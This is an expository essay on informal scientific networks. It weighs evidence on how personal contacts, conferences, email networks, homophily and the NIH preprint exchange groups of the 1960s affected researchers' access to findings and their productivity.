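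He also thought a field should admit people regardless of nationality or social standing, because a more varied network gives dissenters small groups in which to survive. A tightly connected network is more likely to agree too early and stay wrong. However, the sharp threshold and permanent disagreement occur only in infinitely large networks. In a finite network, the loss of openness does damage more gradually, and the copying rule eventually produces unanimity, though dissenters may hold out for a long time.

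The model shows that a network can be very good at reaching agreement without being any good at finding the truth. David argued that false statements would tend to fail in experiments and that this would keep reviving doubts about them, but he left this out of the equations. He also had no data on real fields. The model's agents exchange only opinions, so it doesn't represent what the British laboratories needed. They already believed that the TEA laser worked and needed to know how to build one.

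### How much of the claim survives

A close network can also lose touch with the rest of its discipline. In the early 1970s David Krantz studied how this had happened to operant psychology, which investigates how the consequences of an action affect how likely people or animals are to repeat it. Chubin counted this among the few early studies that looked at a field's ideas and its social life together. Both matter here, because operant psychologists might have grown isolated by talking mainly to one another, or they might have done so because other psychologists' questions did not interest them. The researchers Crane studied named outsiders as often as colleagues in the field, which shows that a field with an active core need not be cut off.

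Chubin found the later literature much more divided than Crane did. Some researchers inferred communities from publications, others insisted on evidence of personal ties, and a third group thought neither approach could explain much unless researchers also studied the science itself. He also quoted the sociologist Warren Hagstrom, who complained that Crane had said almost nothing about the ideas in the fields she studied. Hagstrom added that straight lines or exponential curves fitted most of her graphs of scientific growth just as well as the S-shaped curve she preferred.

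The evidence supports a narrower claim than the one Price and Crane started with. A few well-connected people did a large share of the talking in the fields they examined, but they were not a closed group, and the surveys can't establish whether their contacts made them productive or came as a result of their productivity. Collins provides better evidence that personal contact can be indispensable, though only for one device in its early years.

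Even there, outsiders gradually gained other ways to get a laser. Two Canadian firms began making it, and a British laboratory bought one after failing to build its own. By the time Collins was writing, a journal had also printed unusually detailed instructions, with scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers. An American university laboratory decided to build a laser from this article. Before starting, its staff telephoned the authors to check the measurements, and after the call they decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium.

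## How large was the insiders' head start, and did it affect who did good work?

Collins's laser study showed when know-how had reached a laboratory, but not whether laboratories with better contacts went on to do better physics. Answering that question requires measuring how early insiders heard about results and estimating what they, or the outsiders, would have done with different access. Staff of the American Psychological Association made some of those measurements in the 1960s, with grants from the US National Science Foundation. Decades later, researchers, mostly economists, made the comparisons by looking for events that suddenly changed scientists' access to research for reasons unrelated to their ability.

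### From a finished study to a printed article

William Garvey and Belver Griffith, who worked on the association's project on scientific communication, traced how the contents of a typical psychology article spread before publication. They described the results in Montgomery's symposium volume *The Foundations of Access to Knowledge*.

Once an author could give a fairly complete account of a study, talks, technical reports and circulated manuscripts mostly followed very soon. Journal articles came out six to nine months after submission. Anyone who relied on an abstracting service, which summarises articles for people who don't see the journals themselves, could expect to wait even longer.

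A psychologist who heard an early talk was therefore ahead of the journal's readers by the publication delay plus the time the author took to submit the article. Six to nine months is a low estimate of her head start, and the half-year that Menzel's biochemist gained was not unusual. Where governments kept research secret, as in cryptography, the gap could last years.

Not every article had such a history. In a sample of articles from the association's journals, authors had already reported the contents of half in at least one talk, and of 40 per cent in at least one written form. Some articles must have had both, so the share with any advance report was between 50 and 90 per cent. For the rest, the journal was the first report, unless the author had talked about the work privately, as authors often did. Garvey and Griffith described scientists rushing out of the laboratory to corner the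 first available colleague, well before they had anything complete enough for a talk.

The project also compared technical reports with journal articles on the same work. One report in three was more detailed than the article, and would have been more useful to somebody who wanted to repeat or extend the study. So outsiders who waited for the journal sometimes got less information, as well as getting it later.

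An informal talk might reach at least as many people as looked at the printed article in the months after it appeared. By publication day, few very interested readers were still unaware of the work. Garvey and Griffith thought that most productive researchers were reasonably well informed about their own specialties, but they added "at least those in major institutions". Menzel's study had the same gap, so neither shows how long the news took to reach a capable psychologist at a small college.

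Insiders got a response to their own ideas as well as news of other people's. Scientists told the project that a colleague's interest encouraged them to go ahead with research, and that they tended to delay or even abandon it when nobody seemed interested. Garvey and Griffith reported this as a typical remark, without figures. If it is right, a lack of contacts could keep some studies from starting, and those studies would be missing from a timeline of published articles.

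### What an insider could do with the time

Suppose an insider hears of a result on the day its author submits the article, while an outsider waits for the journal. Call the wait *H* months. If each follow-up study takes *s* months and builds on the one before, the number of studies the insider can start before the outsider reads the article is

*n* = *H*/*s*, rounded up.

The same publication delay matters much more in a field where experiments are quick. If experiments take three months and the journal takes six, an insider can finish two before an outsider starts the first. If the journal takes nine months, she can finish three. With two-week experiments, she can finish thirteen in six months, but if a study takes a year, she will only have started one under either delay.

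An outsider who reads each new result with the same delay stays *H* months behind, but that can be enough for her to lose every race. Suppose she reads the original article and starts on the obvious next experiment. An insider did that experiment months ago and submitted it at once, but the journal hasn't printed it yet. The insider's article will appear *s* months after the original, just as the outsider finishes the same experiment.

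This calculation is close to the worst case, because it assumes that the insider and the outsider want to do the same study. A good result usually raises more questions than a small group can pursue, and an outsider who picks a different one may lose only some time. The calculation also assumes that the insider is free to drop what she is doing and has heard enough to act on, and a rumour that an experiment worked might not be enough. It doesn't show how many insiders used their head start.

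### Did insiders work faster?

Papers that cite the most important recent research are more likely to become important themselves. In an article for VoxEU, the economists Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger warned against reading much into this, because highly productive scientists may form networks and mostly cite one another, as the physicists behind the quantum revolution did. Such scientists might have written excellent papers anyway.

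Better access might help insiders work faster because they hear early. Outsiders might lose work that they would have done with the same information, and they might gain when a field opens its channels. These effects are often conflated, but one can occur without the others. Insiders could work faster without reducing the number of papers anyone else writes. Opening the channels might also do little for outsiders who lack the equipment or know-how to use the information.

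The claim that insiders worked faster has the least evidence behind it. Garvey and Griffith showed that insiders had a head start, but they did not compare what insiders and outsiders produced. The closest evidence comes from research on star scientists. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria et al., 2018), the full study behind the VoxEU article, cites several papers in which stars affected their co-authors' productivity, and others that found no positive effect on colleagues in the same department. If hearing news in the corridor were a large advantage, those colleagues would probably benefit. Co-authors do seem to benefit, but they get the star's ideas, labour and reputation along with the early news, so it is hard to attribute much of the benefit to the head start.

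### Scientists cut off after 1914

There is much stronger evidence that being outsiders kept some scientists from producing work, and most of it comes from the First World War. The war divided the leading scientific countries into the Allies, including Britain, France and later the United States, and the Central Powers, led by Germany. Before the war, German scientists had won more than 40 per cent of the Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry.

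Iaria and colleagues measured the disruption partly from the stamps that Harvard's librarians put on each journal issue when it arrived. Before the war, a leading German chemistry journal took about 26 days to reach Harvard. By 1917 it took about 500. The delay was still around 100 days in the early 1920s and was close to normal by 1927. Delivery of the British journal *Nature* also slowed, but only from 10 days to 27. Harvard had one of the richest libraries in the world, so other universities probably waited longer.

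Personal contact broke down as well. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven between 1915 and 1918. After the war, Allied scientists organised a boycott of their former enemies. Organisers excluded Germans from every international conference in 1919 and still excluded them from about half in 1925. The boycott officially ended in 1926.

Scientists soon cited much less new work from the enemy camp, with its share of citations falling by about 85 per cent relative to research from home. This is more likely because they didn't know about the work than because they read it and refused to cite it out of spite. Citations to enemy research from before the war didn't fall, and a scientist acting from hostility would presumably have dropped those too.

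To find out whether this affected what scientists achieved, the three economists followed 8,734 people who already held university posts by 1914. The method, called difference in differences, compares how much two groups changed over the same period. Here one group had relied on leading research from enemy countries before the war, and the other had relied on leading research from home. In simplified form, the model is

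*Y* = *S* + *T* + *βRP* + other factors.

*Y* is the number of papers a scientist published in a given year in 160 top journals, *S* is that scientist's usual level, and *T* is whatever affected all scientists that year. *R* is the share of pre-war references in the scientist's field and country that went to leading research from the enemy camp. *P* is 0 up to 1914 and 1 afterwards. *β* measures how much more output changed after 1914 for scientists who had depended on the enemy's best work. When only the top 1 per cent of papers counted as leading research, the estimate of *β* was about −1.7, with output measured in standard deviations. Where *R* was ten percentage points higher, yearly output fell by a further 0.17 standard deviations.

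German biochemistry led the world, and 32 per cent of American biochemists' citations to leading research had gone to enemy countries, against 6 per cent for American biologists. The estimate implies that after 1914 the biochemists each published an average of 0.15 fewer papers a year than if they had fared like the biologists, a drop of about a third. Scientists who had depended on foreign frontier research also produced less work of the kind that earned Nobel nominations. They introduced fewer new scientific terms in their titles, and fewer that later appeared in patents.

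Access to the very best research seems to have mattered most. When the economists widened their definition from the top 1 per cent of papers to the top 3 per cent, the estimated effect fell by more than half. Scientists of above-average productivity also lost 5 to 15 times as many papers as the rest. Some of that gap is arithmetic, because the average scientist in the data published only about one paper every four years in these journals, and people who publish almost nothing can't lose much. Still, the gap counts against the idea that able people manage perfectly well without access.

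The result held up when the economists tested whether wartime deaths, fighting on home soil or the recruitment of chemists to make weapons could explain it, and when they compared scientists only within the same field and the same camp. A less conclusive check looked at scientists who had relied on friendly foreign countries. If lost access was responsible, they should have suffered less, because journals from those countries kept arriving. The estimated effect on them was about half as large, but the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant on the narrowest definition of leading research.

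The bigger difficulty in applying this study to invisible colleges is that the war cut off everything at once. An American biochemist lost German journals, visitors and letters together, so the study can't separate the damage caused by losing informal contact from the rest. The timing offers a small clue. By the early 1920s the journals were only about three months late, far less than the six to nine months that an ordinary psychologist waited in the 1960s. Yet the biochemists and others like them had not caught up by 1930. Personal ties may have taken longer to rebuild than the postal service, or a few missed years may have put people permanently off course. Either way, the shock was much harsher than what most outsiders experience, so it doesn't show that hearing about work six months late would reduce a researcher's output of papers by a third.

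### A conference cancelled by a hurricane

A cancelled conference was a milder test that affected only personal contact. In August 2012 the American Political Science Association called off its annual meeting in New Orleans with less than 48 hours' notice because Hurricane Isaac was approaching. Almost 3,000 people had been due to present papers. The association posted them the printed programme, so they could still see who was working on what, but they missed the presentations, comments and conversations.

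De Leon and McQuillin (2020), in *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact*, compared the 2012 papers with those from the association's previous three meetings. They used the Midwest Political Science Association's meeting, which went ahead every year, to control for other changes in 2012. Their sample included 29,142 papers in total.

Four years later, 14.5 per cent of the papers from the cancelled meeting had been cited at least once. The main estimate was that holding the meeting would have raised that share by 5.7 percentage points, or about 39 per cent. It would also have brought each paper roughly four to seven more downloads. The main estimate is fairly fragile, because it became slightly smaller and lost statistical significance when the comparison was limited to papers whose authors had similar records. There was also no reliable effect after four years on a paper's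 chance of getting five or more citations.

Authors who had the fewest connections to begin with lost the most, such as those outside the top ten universities and those with no earlier publications. Their papers lost citations from researchers in general, not especially from people who would have attended the conference. De Leon and McQuillin took this to mean that presenting a paper and getting comments on it helps a newcomer finish it. Papers from the cancelled meeting were also less likely to be online two years later. This fits their explanation but leaves open how much better the papers would have been, since an unreleased paper gets no citations, however good it is.

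For well-known authors, the clearest gain from conferences was instead in citations from the other people due to appear in the same session, namely the chair, the discussant and the other presenters. Apparently these authors needed colleagues to hear about the paper but didn't need help with it. This is reasonable evidence that people at a session learn of work they would otherwise miss, or at least take more notice of it. We can't tell from it whether they did anything faster as a result.

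In *Lost in the Storm*, the same two economists and Raquel Campos found that the cancellation made would-be attendees 16 per cent less likely to write a paper with somebody else from the conference. New partnerships were more likely to form within existing cliques. But de Leon and McQuillin report that the would-be attendees produced no fewer papers afterwards, even allowing for quality. Missing one meeting seems to have changed whom people worked with and what became of the papers they had planned to present, but to have had little effect on their overall output.

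That limits what one can claim for a single meeting. Other experiments they cite suggest that brief contact can still have an effect. A ninety-minute brainstorming session at one institution made participants substantially more likely to collaborate. A mentoring workshop affected how much its participants later published and how often they applied for grants.

The hurricane closed a large political science meeting with many young researchers and a discussant for every session, so the findings may not apply to other fields or kinds of meeting. An invitation-only workshop of thirty specialists might help its attendees more and help nobody else. We can't test that with the hurricane closure, because hundreds of little-known authors had already been accepted to the meeting.

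### The arrival of BITNET

The best evidence on opening a communication channel comes from BITNET, an early computer network that gave American academics email. Universities joined at different times, mostly in the 1980s, so economists can compare changes at a university after it connected with changes over the same years at universities that hadn't yet connected.

*Restructuring Research* (Agrawal and Goldfarb, 2008) combined the dates when universities connected to BITNET with the authorship of papers in seven leading engineering journals. BITNET increased collaboration between universities. Middle-ranking universities benefited most, largely by working more with the top ones, which suggests that email gave their staff a way into networks that had mostly excluded them.

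However, the lowest-ranked universities, which presumably started with the worst access, did not benefit most. The effect was also largest for pairs of universities in the same place, whose researchers could easily have met already. Email seems to have worked best as an addition to personal contact, as one would expect from Collins's laser study.

The results for life scientists are similar. Ding, Levin and colleagues (2010), in *The Impact of Information Technology on Academic Scientists' Productivity and Collaboration Patterns*, studied a random sample of 3,114 researchers at 314 American institutions over 25 years. Having BITNET on campus increased how much they published and how many people they worked with, and some groups gained more than others. The increase in publishing adds to the engineering study, because a rise in joint papers alone could mean that people had merely swapped one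 kind of project for another.

These studies are weaker evidence than the hurricane in one respect, because universities chose when to join BITNET. An ambitious university might have joined early and improved its research at the same time for other reasons. The studies also can't isolate the effect of the head start, because email could carry an unpublished draft but also made it much easier to write a paper with someone 500 miles away. They do support the claim that people outside the top institutions can produce more when it becomes easier to reach the people inside them.

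*ICT, Collaboration, and Innovation*, a study of patents, found that inventors with university connections patented substantially more after BITNET arrived, mainly because they formed new teams. The extra patents were closely related to science. Corporate inventors with no university ties showed no such increase, so they got no measurable benefit from the new network. Their lack of increase also makes it less likely that the whole country was simply patenting more.

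## Who was left out of informal scientific networks, and why?

A new channel such as BITNET is of little use to a researcher with nobody to write to, so it matters who has contacts and how they got them. The best test of fairness would compare how much access equally able people had. But hardly anyone has recorded who received drafts and gossip, so most studies count something easier to observe, such as joint papers, replies to emails or research grants.

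### Measuring homophily

Measures of homophily, the tendency to form ties with similar people, have to account for group sizes, because members of a large group will mostly know one another even if nobody prefers similar people. In a field that is 80 per cent men, a researcher who chose ten contacts at random would choose about eight men.

An index that the sociologist James Coleman introduced in 1958 allows for this. If *s* is the share of a group's ties that are internal and *w* is the group's share of the field, the index is

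(*s* − *w*) / (1 − *w*).

The numerator is how far the group's share of internal ties exceeds the lottery level, and the denominator is the most it could exceed it. An index of 0 means no homophily, and 1 means members have no ties outside the group. Currarini, Jackson and Pin (2010) compare two groups that each have 96 per cent of their friendships inside the group. The index is only 0.2 for a group that makes up 95 per cent of the population, but 0.96 for one that makes up 5 per cent.

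Take a field of 20 women and 80 men who have ten contacts each, and suppose that 40 per cent of the women's contacts are women. The women have 200 contacts between them, of whom 80 are women and 120 are men. Those 120 ties are also the men's ties to women. The men have 800 contacts, so the other 680, or 85 per cent, are men. The index is

for women: (0.40 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.25

for men: (0.85 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.25.

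The two figures always match when both groups have the same average number of contacts, but the effect on individuals is very different. Without homophily, the average woman would know eight men and the average man would know two women. With it, she knows six men and he knows 1.5 women. He would hardly notice the change, while she has lost two of her eight contacts among men, who make up most of the field.

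Anything above the lottery level may reflect limited opportunities to meet as well as choice. Currarini, Jackson and Pin (2009), in *Identifying Sources of Racial Homophily in High School Friendship Networks*, tried to separate the two. They found significant effects of both: American students preferred friends of their own race, and they also met students of their own race more often than the school's make-up would predict. Scientists who work in different specialties or buildings may likewise have few chances to meet, so an index of 0.25 doesn't show that they were avoiding each other.

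### Women's co-authors

Joint papers are a poor record of conversations, but they show that people were in touch. In *Gender differences in scientific collaborations*, Araújo, Araújo and colleagues (2017) analysed more than 270,000 scientists and found that men were more likely to collaborate with other men, while women divided their collaborations more evenly between men and women. The difference appeared in every field, though in engineering it disappeared among scientists with many collaborators.

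Women don't seem to collaborate less in general. *Gender differences in research collaboration* (2018) reports that in most disciplines a slightly higher percentage of women than men had collaborated on papers. Even in the exceptions, such as physics and mathematics, women wrote a larger share of their papers with others. The findings on international collaboration are more mixed. In *Gender Disparities in International Research Collaboration* (2020), a study of 25,000 university professors, men collaborated more across borders overall. Among economists, men were more likely to have any foreign co-author, but women were more likely to do a large share of their work with foreign co-authors.

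The number of different people a researcher works with may matter more than how often she collaborates. Prummer, Goyal and Ductor (2021), in *Gender and Collaboration*, used a database of 921,976 economics articles published between 1970 and 2017 to study authors who were still publishing at least five years after their first paper. After adjusting for experience and field, women had an average of 2.30 co-authors over any five years, 14 per cent fewer than the average of 2.68 for men.

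Women also worked with the same co-authors more often, and their co-authors were more likely to have worked with one another. Such a tight network can build trust, but its members tend to hear the same news from several people. In the theory that Prummer and colleagues drew on, a looser network is better for research because it brings in more new information, which is especially valuable when nobody knows which projects will work.

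These differences persisted as more women entered economics. Women's share of authors rose from 6 per cent in the early 1970s to 29 per cent in the early 2010s, while the gap in co-authors widened slightly. The differences also did not shrink much when the economists allowed for where people worked, at least among the 395 institutions they could identify reliably. Sociology had a similar but smaller gap in co-authors, of about 8 per cent.

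### Asking a stranger

*Sharing of science is most likely among male scientists* (Massen, Bauer and colleagues, 2017) examined who gets smaller favours than co-authorship, which usually takes months of work. The team emailed 292 researchers in comparative psychology and social cognition to ask for a copy of a recent paper, and later asked 110 of them whether they would in principle share the data from a study. The requests came from a male student, a female student, a male postdoctoral researcher and a female postdoctoral researcher, and the team assigned recipients to them more or less at random.

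In a study by Massen's team, about 78 per cent of researchers sent a paper when asked, and 58.5 per cent were willing to share data. Men responding to requests from other men were roughly 15 percentage points more likely to agree than researchers in any other pairing of sexes, and the difference was larger for data. The team suggested that an "old boy" network might be responsible.

Van de Velde and Heller (2020), in *The data do not support the existence of an ‘Old Boy network’*, reanalysed the results and disagreed. If men favour men, the sex of the person asking must matter more to male recipients than to female ones. They tested for this difference directly, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.061). They also ran the original procedure on random data 10,000 times. It falsely detected favouritism in nearly 30 per cent of runs, compared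 with about 5 per cent for a sound test.

Massen, Bauer and colleagues (2020) replied that 15 points is a large difference, that several analyses pointed in the same direction, and that other scientists should repeat the experiment. They defended the 30 per cent by citing a similar figure for how often a significant result turns out to be false, but that is a different quantity, so it doesn't answer the criticism. Only two men and two women sent the emails, so it would also be hard to rule out that something else about those four people explained the difference. The experiment is a reason to investigate favouritism, but not good evidence of it.

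A much larger experiment covered country and institution as well as sex. For *Estimating social bias in data sharing behaviours*, Acciai, Schneider and Nielsen (2023) posed as students about to start a PhD and requested data from authors who had stated in *Nature*-portfolio journals or the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that their data were available on request. The invented students had male or female names, either Chinese or Anglo-Saxon, and gave their university as Carnegie Mellon or the less prestigious Baylor in the United States, or Zhejiang or the less prestigious Chongqing in China. No student with an Anglo-Saxon name wrote from China, because the researchers thought that would look implausible.

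Before collecting any data, they registered four predictions: authors would be less willing to share with women, with people who had Chinese names, with people in China and with people at less prestigious universities. The results from 1,634 authors confirmed none of them. If anything, the authors were slightly more willing to help the Baylor student than the one at Carnegie Mellon, perhaps because they saw her as less of a competitor, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Acciai and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment with 200 economists, in which it made almost no difference whether the request came from Columbia University or the University of Warsaw.

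The one sign of bias was that authors who opened the email and saw a Chinese name were 7 percentage points less likely to reply at all. The disadvantage was concentrated among men with Chinese names, who were 10 points less likely to get a reply than men with Anglo-Saxon names. The researchers had not preregistered replies as an outcome, and they called the finding about men with Chinese names suggestive because the results had confirmed none of their four predictions. They thought publicity about alleged Chinese theft of intellectual property might have made authors suspicious.

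The experiment mainly shows how little help any stranger can expect. Only 14 per cent of the authors shared data or said they would, although all had promised to in print. An outsider may therefore fail to get data even if nobody discriminates against her. But people in an invisible college mostly share with people they know, and emailing them as an unknown student can't show whether they choose those people fairly.

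### Race and research grants

The best-known figures on race in American science come from *Race, Ethnicity, and NIH Research Awards* (Ginther, Schaffer and colleagues, 2011), which examined 83,188 applications for the main research grant of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 2000 and 2006. About 29 per cent of applications from white scientists succeeded. The rate was 13 percentage points lower for Black scientists and 4 points lower for Asian scientists.

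The gap for Black applicants was still 10 points after adjusting for education, training, employer, earlier grants and publications. Among people who were already US citizens when they received their doctorates, the gap for Asian applicants was half as large and no longer statistically significant. Nationality, or where people had trained, may therefore explain much of the gap for Asian applicants.

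The study measured funding and had no information on contacts, so it can't show that informal networks caused the gap, but it suggests where they might matter. Proposals that reviewers scored well were equally likely to be funded whatever the applicant's race, so the gap arose earlier, when reviewers decided which proposals to score and how highly. Reviewers did not see an applicant's race, though they could sometimes guess it from a name or a university. Black scientists were also less likely to revise and resubmit a rejected proposal; 45 per cent did so, compared with 64 per cent of white scientists. A colleague who knows how NIH committees work can tell an applicant that a rejected proposal is worth resubmitting. Ginther and colleagues suggested more help with resubmission.

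Membership of the committees is also partly informal. *Perceived Barriers to Serving on National Institutes of Health Scientific Review Groups* explains that the NIH invites scientists to serve and has general requirements, such as a history of funding and publication, but no concrete criteria. Applicants who had served on a committee were 8 percentage points more likely to win a grant than similar applicants who had not. They might have learned something useful by serving, or the NIH might have invited them because they were already good at winning grants.

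### Exclusion with and without a rule

Some exclusion was deliberate. The historian Margaret Rossiter documented how scientific clubs and meetings in the United States excluded women. After the First World War, Allied scientists kept Germans out of conferences. In such cases people were excluded regardless of their ability, so there is no need to infer bias from statistics.

Networks can also leave people out without any such rule, most simply because people invite those they know. Menzel's scientists often took their questions to acquaintances, and nearly all of Collins's laboratories found help through an existing connection. In the hypothetical field of 20 women and 80 men, a man who invites all ten of his contacts to a small workshop will invite 1.5 women on average, while a woman will invite four. If women hold a fifth of the workshops, matching their share of the field, the average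 across all workshops is two women in ten, the same as if guests were chosen at random. Homophily therefore reduces women's share of invitations only if men do more than their share of the inviting. The sex, race and nationality of the few people at the core of a field can matter more than how everyone else behaves.

Referral doesn't necessarily make this worse. If the male organiser asks each of his contacts to suggest one of theirs at random, the expected share of women rises from 15 per cent to nearly 19. In practice, though, people suggest researchers they can vouch for and think the organiser will like, rather than choosing at random. Nobody will suggest a researcher who has no contacts, however many people the organiser asks.

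People who work in the same place also learn things by chance, as Menzel's zoologist did when he went to buy wire. This favours scientists in large departments and in cities with several laboratories. Someone at a small college or in another country can be at a disadvantage even if every scientist would gladly answer her questions, because she doesn't know there is anything to ask.

An early advantage can then grow. The sociologist Robert Merton used the term "Matthew effect" for the way well-known scientists receive more credit than unknown ones for similar work, after a verse in Matthew's Gospel in which those who already have something are given more. Credit attracts grants, students and invitations, which make further good work easier. Sociologists call this wider process cumulative advantage. Suppose two equally able researchers start with ten contacts and eight, and each number grows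 by 10 per cent a year because existing contacts introduce new ones. After ten years they have about 26 and 21, so the gap has grown from two to five even though everyone they met treated them alike.

The NIH figures fit this account. Applicants with an earlier NIH grant were 8 percentage points more likely to succeed than similar applicants without one, and those at the 30 best-funded institutions were nearly 10 points more likely to succeed than those at institutions ranked below 200. *NIH Uncovers Racial Disparity in Grant Awards* (Kaiser, 2011) raises the possibility that the racial gap came from a series of slight advantages for white scientists. Funding has also become more concentrated. The number of scientists leading three or more NIH projects tripled between 1991 and 2020, according to *Gender, Racial, and Ethnic and Inequities in Receipt of Multiple National Institutes* (Nguyen,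 Chaudhry and colleagues, 2023). Women and Black scientists were under-represented in this group, even after adjustment for career stage and type of degree. But a scientist who is better than her rivals will also win grants repeatedly, so none of this proves that early luck was responsible.

### Do networks just reward productivity?

People with many contacts may have them because they do more good work. Researchers want to talk to colleagues who have something to offer, and this was true of nearly all the laboratories Collins studied. If that were the whole explanation, equally productive people would be equally well connected. We can't use the 14 per cent gap among economists to test this, because Prummer and colleagues adjusted it for experience and field but not for previous publications.

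Their analysis of later output is a better test. They weighted each article by its journal's influence and divided the credit among its authors. On a logarithmic scale, women produced about 10.6 per cent less than men with similar experience in similar fields. The gap was 6.2 per cent among authors who also had similar past output, and fell to 5.1 per cent when the economists added differences in earlier co-author networks. Past output therefore accounted for much of the gap, and networks for a further 1.1 points.

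That figure may be too low. If a woman published little early on because she had few contacts, adjusting for her past output hides some of that harm. Without that adjustment, accounting for networks reduces the gap by 3.2 points, from 10.6 to 7.4 per cent. This larger figure may be too high, because it counts the effect of any talent that attracted co-authors as an effect of networks. The economists used networks from at least five years earlier, so the contacts were not a result of the output they were trying to explain. Even so, they said they could not establish cause and effect, and would need data on matters such as family constraints to find out why the networks differed.

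Past productivity explains less of the gap in NIH grants, most of which remained after Ginther's team adjusted for publications and citations. However, in *Publications as predictors of racial and ethnic differences in NIH research awards*, Ginther, Basner and colleagues (2018) used details from 2,397 applicants' biographical sketches and found that the gap between Black and white applicants narrowed when they accounted for publications more fully. The original study may therefore have overstated how similar the applicants were. As with the economists, though, publication records could themselves reflect earlier differences in access.

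Sorting by productivity probably explains a large part of who was left out, but the evidence suggests it doesn't explain everything. Some rules excluded women or Germans regardless of their work. The hurricane that cancelled the political scientists' conference also had nothing to do with talent, yet authors with few connections lost the most from the cancellation.

It is less clear how much of the remaining disadvantage comes from homophily. In economics, men and women have continued to favour co-authors of their own sex, but Ductor and Prummer (2023) found in *Gender Homophily, Collaboration, and Output* that this neither restricted collaboration nor prevented better work. Having fewer contacts might hold women back even if the sex of those contacts makes little difference. Ductor and Prummer concluded that bringing more women into economics would not be enough to remove the inequality.

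## Why did the NIH preprint experiment end in 1967?

Mailing drafts to everyone in a field could let researchers with few contacts see them too. The NIH tried this from February 1961 to February 1967. It copied biologists' unpublished papers and mailed them free to other members of the same Information Exchange Group. The groups were still growing fast when the NIH closed them.

### How the groups worked

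The idea came from conversations in January 1961 between Errett Albritton, an NIH administrator, and two biochemists, David Green and Philip Handler. According to Heenan and Weeks (1971), in *Informal Communication Among Scientists*, a member mailed a document to the NIH, whose printing office photographed it and made a copy for everyone in the group. Nobody reviewed or edited these "memos", and the NIH didn't send them to libraries.

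The first group, chaired by Green, had 32 members who studied how cells release energy from food. Each group's chairman, usually a leading scientist in the field, invited the first members. Others could apply or be nominated by a member, but they had to be actively working on the subject, and the chairman made the final decision. Members agreed to credit a memo's author if there was a question about who had found something first.

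The groups were mostly a faster way to get journal articles, although Albritton wanted them to carry discussion as well, and each memo's cover called the scheme a "continuing international congress by mail". About 90 per cent of the memos in Green's group were papers that later came out in journals. In a 1965 survey of the group on interferon, a substance that helps cells resist viruses, only 15 of 120 respondents mentioned useful comments on a draft as a way the group had speeded up progress.

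### Growth and cost

Green described his group in *Science* in January 1964, and the NIH soon set up others, on subjects such as blood clotting and immunology. James Watson and Marshall Nirenberg launched the seventh, on nucleic acids and the genetic code, in early 1966. More than 1,100 scientists signed up immediately, according to Cobb (2017), in *The prehistory of biology preprints*. By the close, the seven groups had 3,663 members in 46 countries and had circulated 2,561 memos. (Cobb dates these totals to the end of 1965, but the NIH counted only 1,800 members that October.)

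Printing costs could rise much faster than membership, because each new member both received memos and could submit them. If a group has *n* members who each submit *m* memos a year, the NIH has to print about

*m* × *n* × *n* = *mn*²

copies. Doubling the membership therefore quadruples the printing. Splitting the group into two equal halves would cut the printing by half, and some members did suggest smaller groups.

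In late 1965 the NIH was spending about $160,000 a year to send out about 337,000 copies of memos, at 48 cents each. It expected to spend over $400,000 the following year, even though the cost per copy would fall to 41 cents. Members of the nucleic acids group were receiving about 15 memos a week. The NIH had also fallen behind with the mailing, and some memos took two months to go out, roughly as long as *Science* took to print a paper.

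### Did the groups widen access?

As the groups were closing, the NIH asked all members how much earlier memos had reached them than the printed articles. It put the average at five to six months. Heenan and Weeks objected that 60 per cent of respondents had chosen a figure between one and six months. But the midpoints of the ranges chosen average about five and a half months, so the NIH summarized the answers fairly. In the nucleic acids group, which was the largest, the most common answer was one to three months, compared with six to twelve in all the others. Delays at the NIH may have shortened that group's lead.

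Many members also said the memos had affected their work. Of the 483 people who answered a question about this, 456 cited a memo that had helped with a research decision, and 235 of those said one had saved them from duplicating research. Cobb reports the 456 as 94 per cent of respondents, but they were only 42 per cent of the 1,077 people who returned the questionnaire and 12 per cent of all members. People who had benefited were probably keener to answer, especially as the form arrived at about the same time as news of the closure. But the form asked for specific memo numbers, which some of them must have forgotten. The survey didn't compare members with similar scientists outside the groups, so it can't show that the scheme made anyone more productive.

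Some of the scientists with the best contacts saw little need for the experiment. Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, turned down Albritton's first invitation and said the idea of more such communication "fills me with horror". He had spent much of the previous six years circulating informal papers in his own network, the RNA Tie Club. Sydney Brenner declined to help set up a group in 1963 because he thought existing informal contacts were enough. They may have been enough for him, but they didn't help biologists who didn't know him. Crick later changed his mind and circulated his "wobble hypothesis", about how cells read the genetic code, through the nucleic acids group.

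Green claimed that evidence of active work in the field was the only qualification for joining his group. By his count, 329 of its 725 members lived outside the United States, in 32 countries. Across all seven groups, 58 per cent of members were American. Price and Beaver, who had analysed one group, thought the American share was high because the groups were still spreading. There were 101 members in Russia and 32 in India, but few in poorer countries generally. Heenan and Weeks sorted 1,042 comments from the final survey and found 85 that praised the service's value to people in remote places.

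But the scheme did little for anyone outside research. Till (2000), a Canadian cancer researcher, concluded in an email to a discussion list that it had effectively excluded people who wanted to use the papers for teaching or clinical medicine. Membership was also limited to scientists above the level of graduate student, and those who hoped to move into a field could not receive its memos until they were working in it.

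A working scientist could apply to join a group without knowing any of its members, so the groups extended beyond existing friendships. Researchers abroad probably gained most from this. We can't tell how many members had previously lacked contacts, because the published figures give their countries but not their employers, career stage or sex.

### The case for and against the memos

Supporters valued the speed, and some also wanted a way around journal referees. Green complained about the "overzealous or overopinionated reviewer" who could hold up a good paper. Michael Woodruff, an Edinburgh professor in the immunology group, wrote to *Nature* that keeping up with even one limited field might mean regularly looking at several dozen journals. He found his membership enormously valuable.

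The first organised opposition came from the American Association of Immunologists, which published its own journal. At its annual meeting in April 1966, the association voted 56 to 39 that the immunology group should not continue. It argued that the memos were really unrefereed publications and might eventually replace the journals. Thomas Jukes, a scientist at Berkeley, replied that such a change would usually be called "evolution". The association also thought the memos encouraged a scramble for priority and used money that should have gone to research.

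The association had an obvious interest in protecting its journal, but some of its objections were reasonable. One was that a government agency should not circulate research to a selected group. When a paper went to hundreds of scientists but no libraries, it was in many ways already published for those who received it, while everyone else had to wait for the journal.

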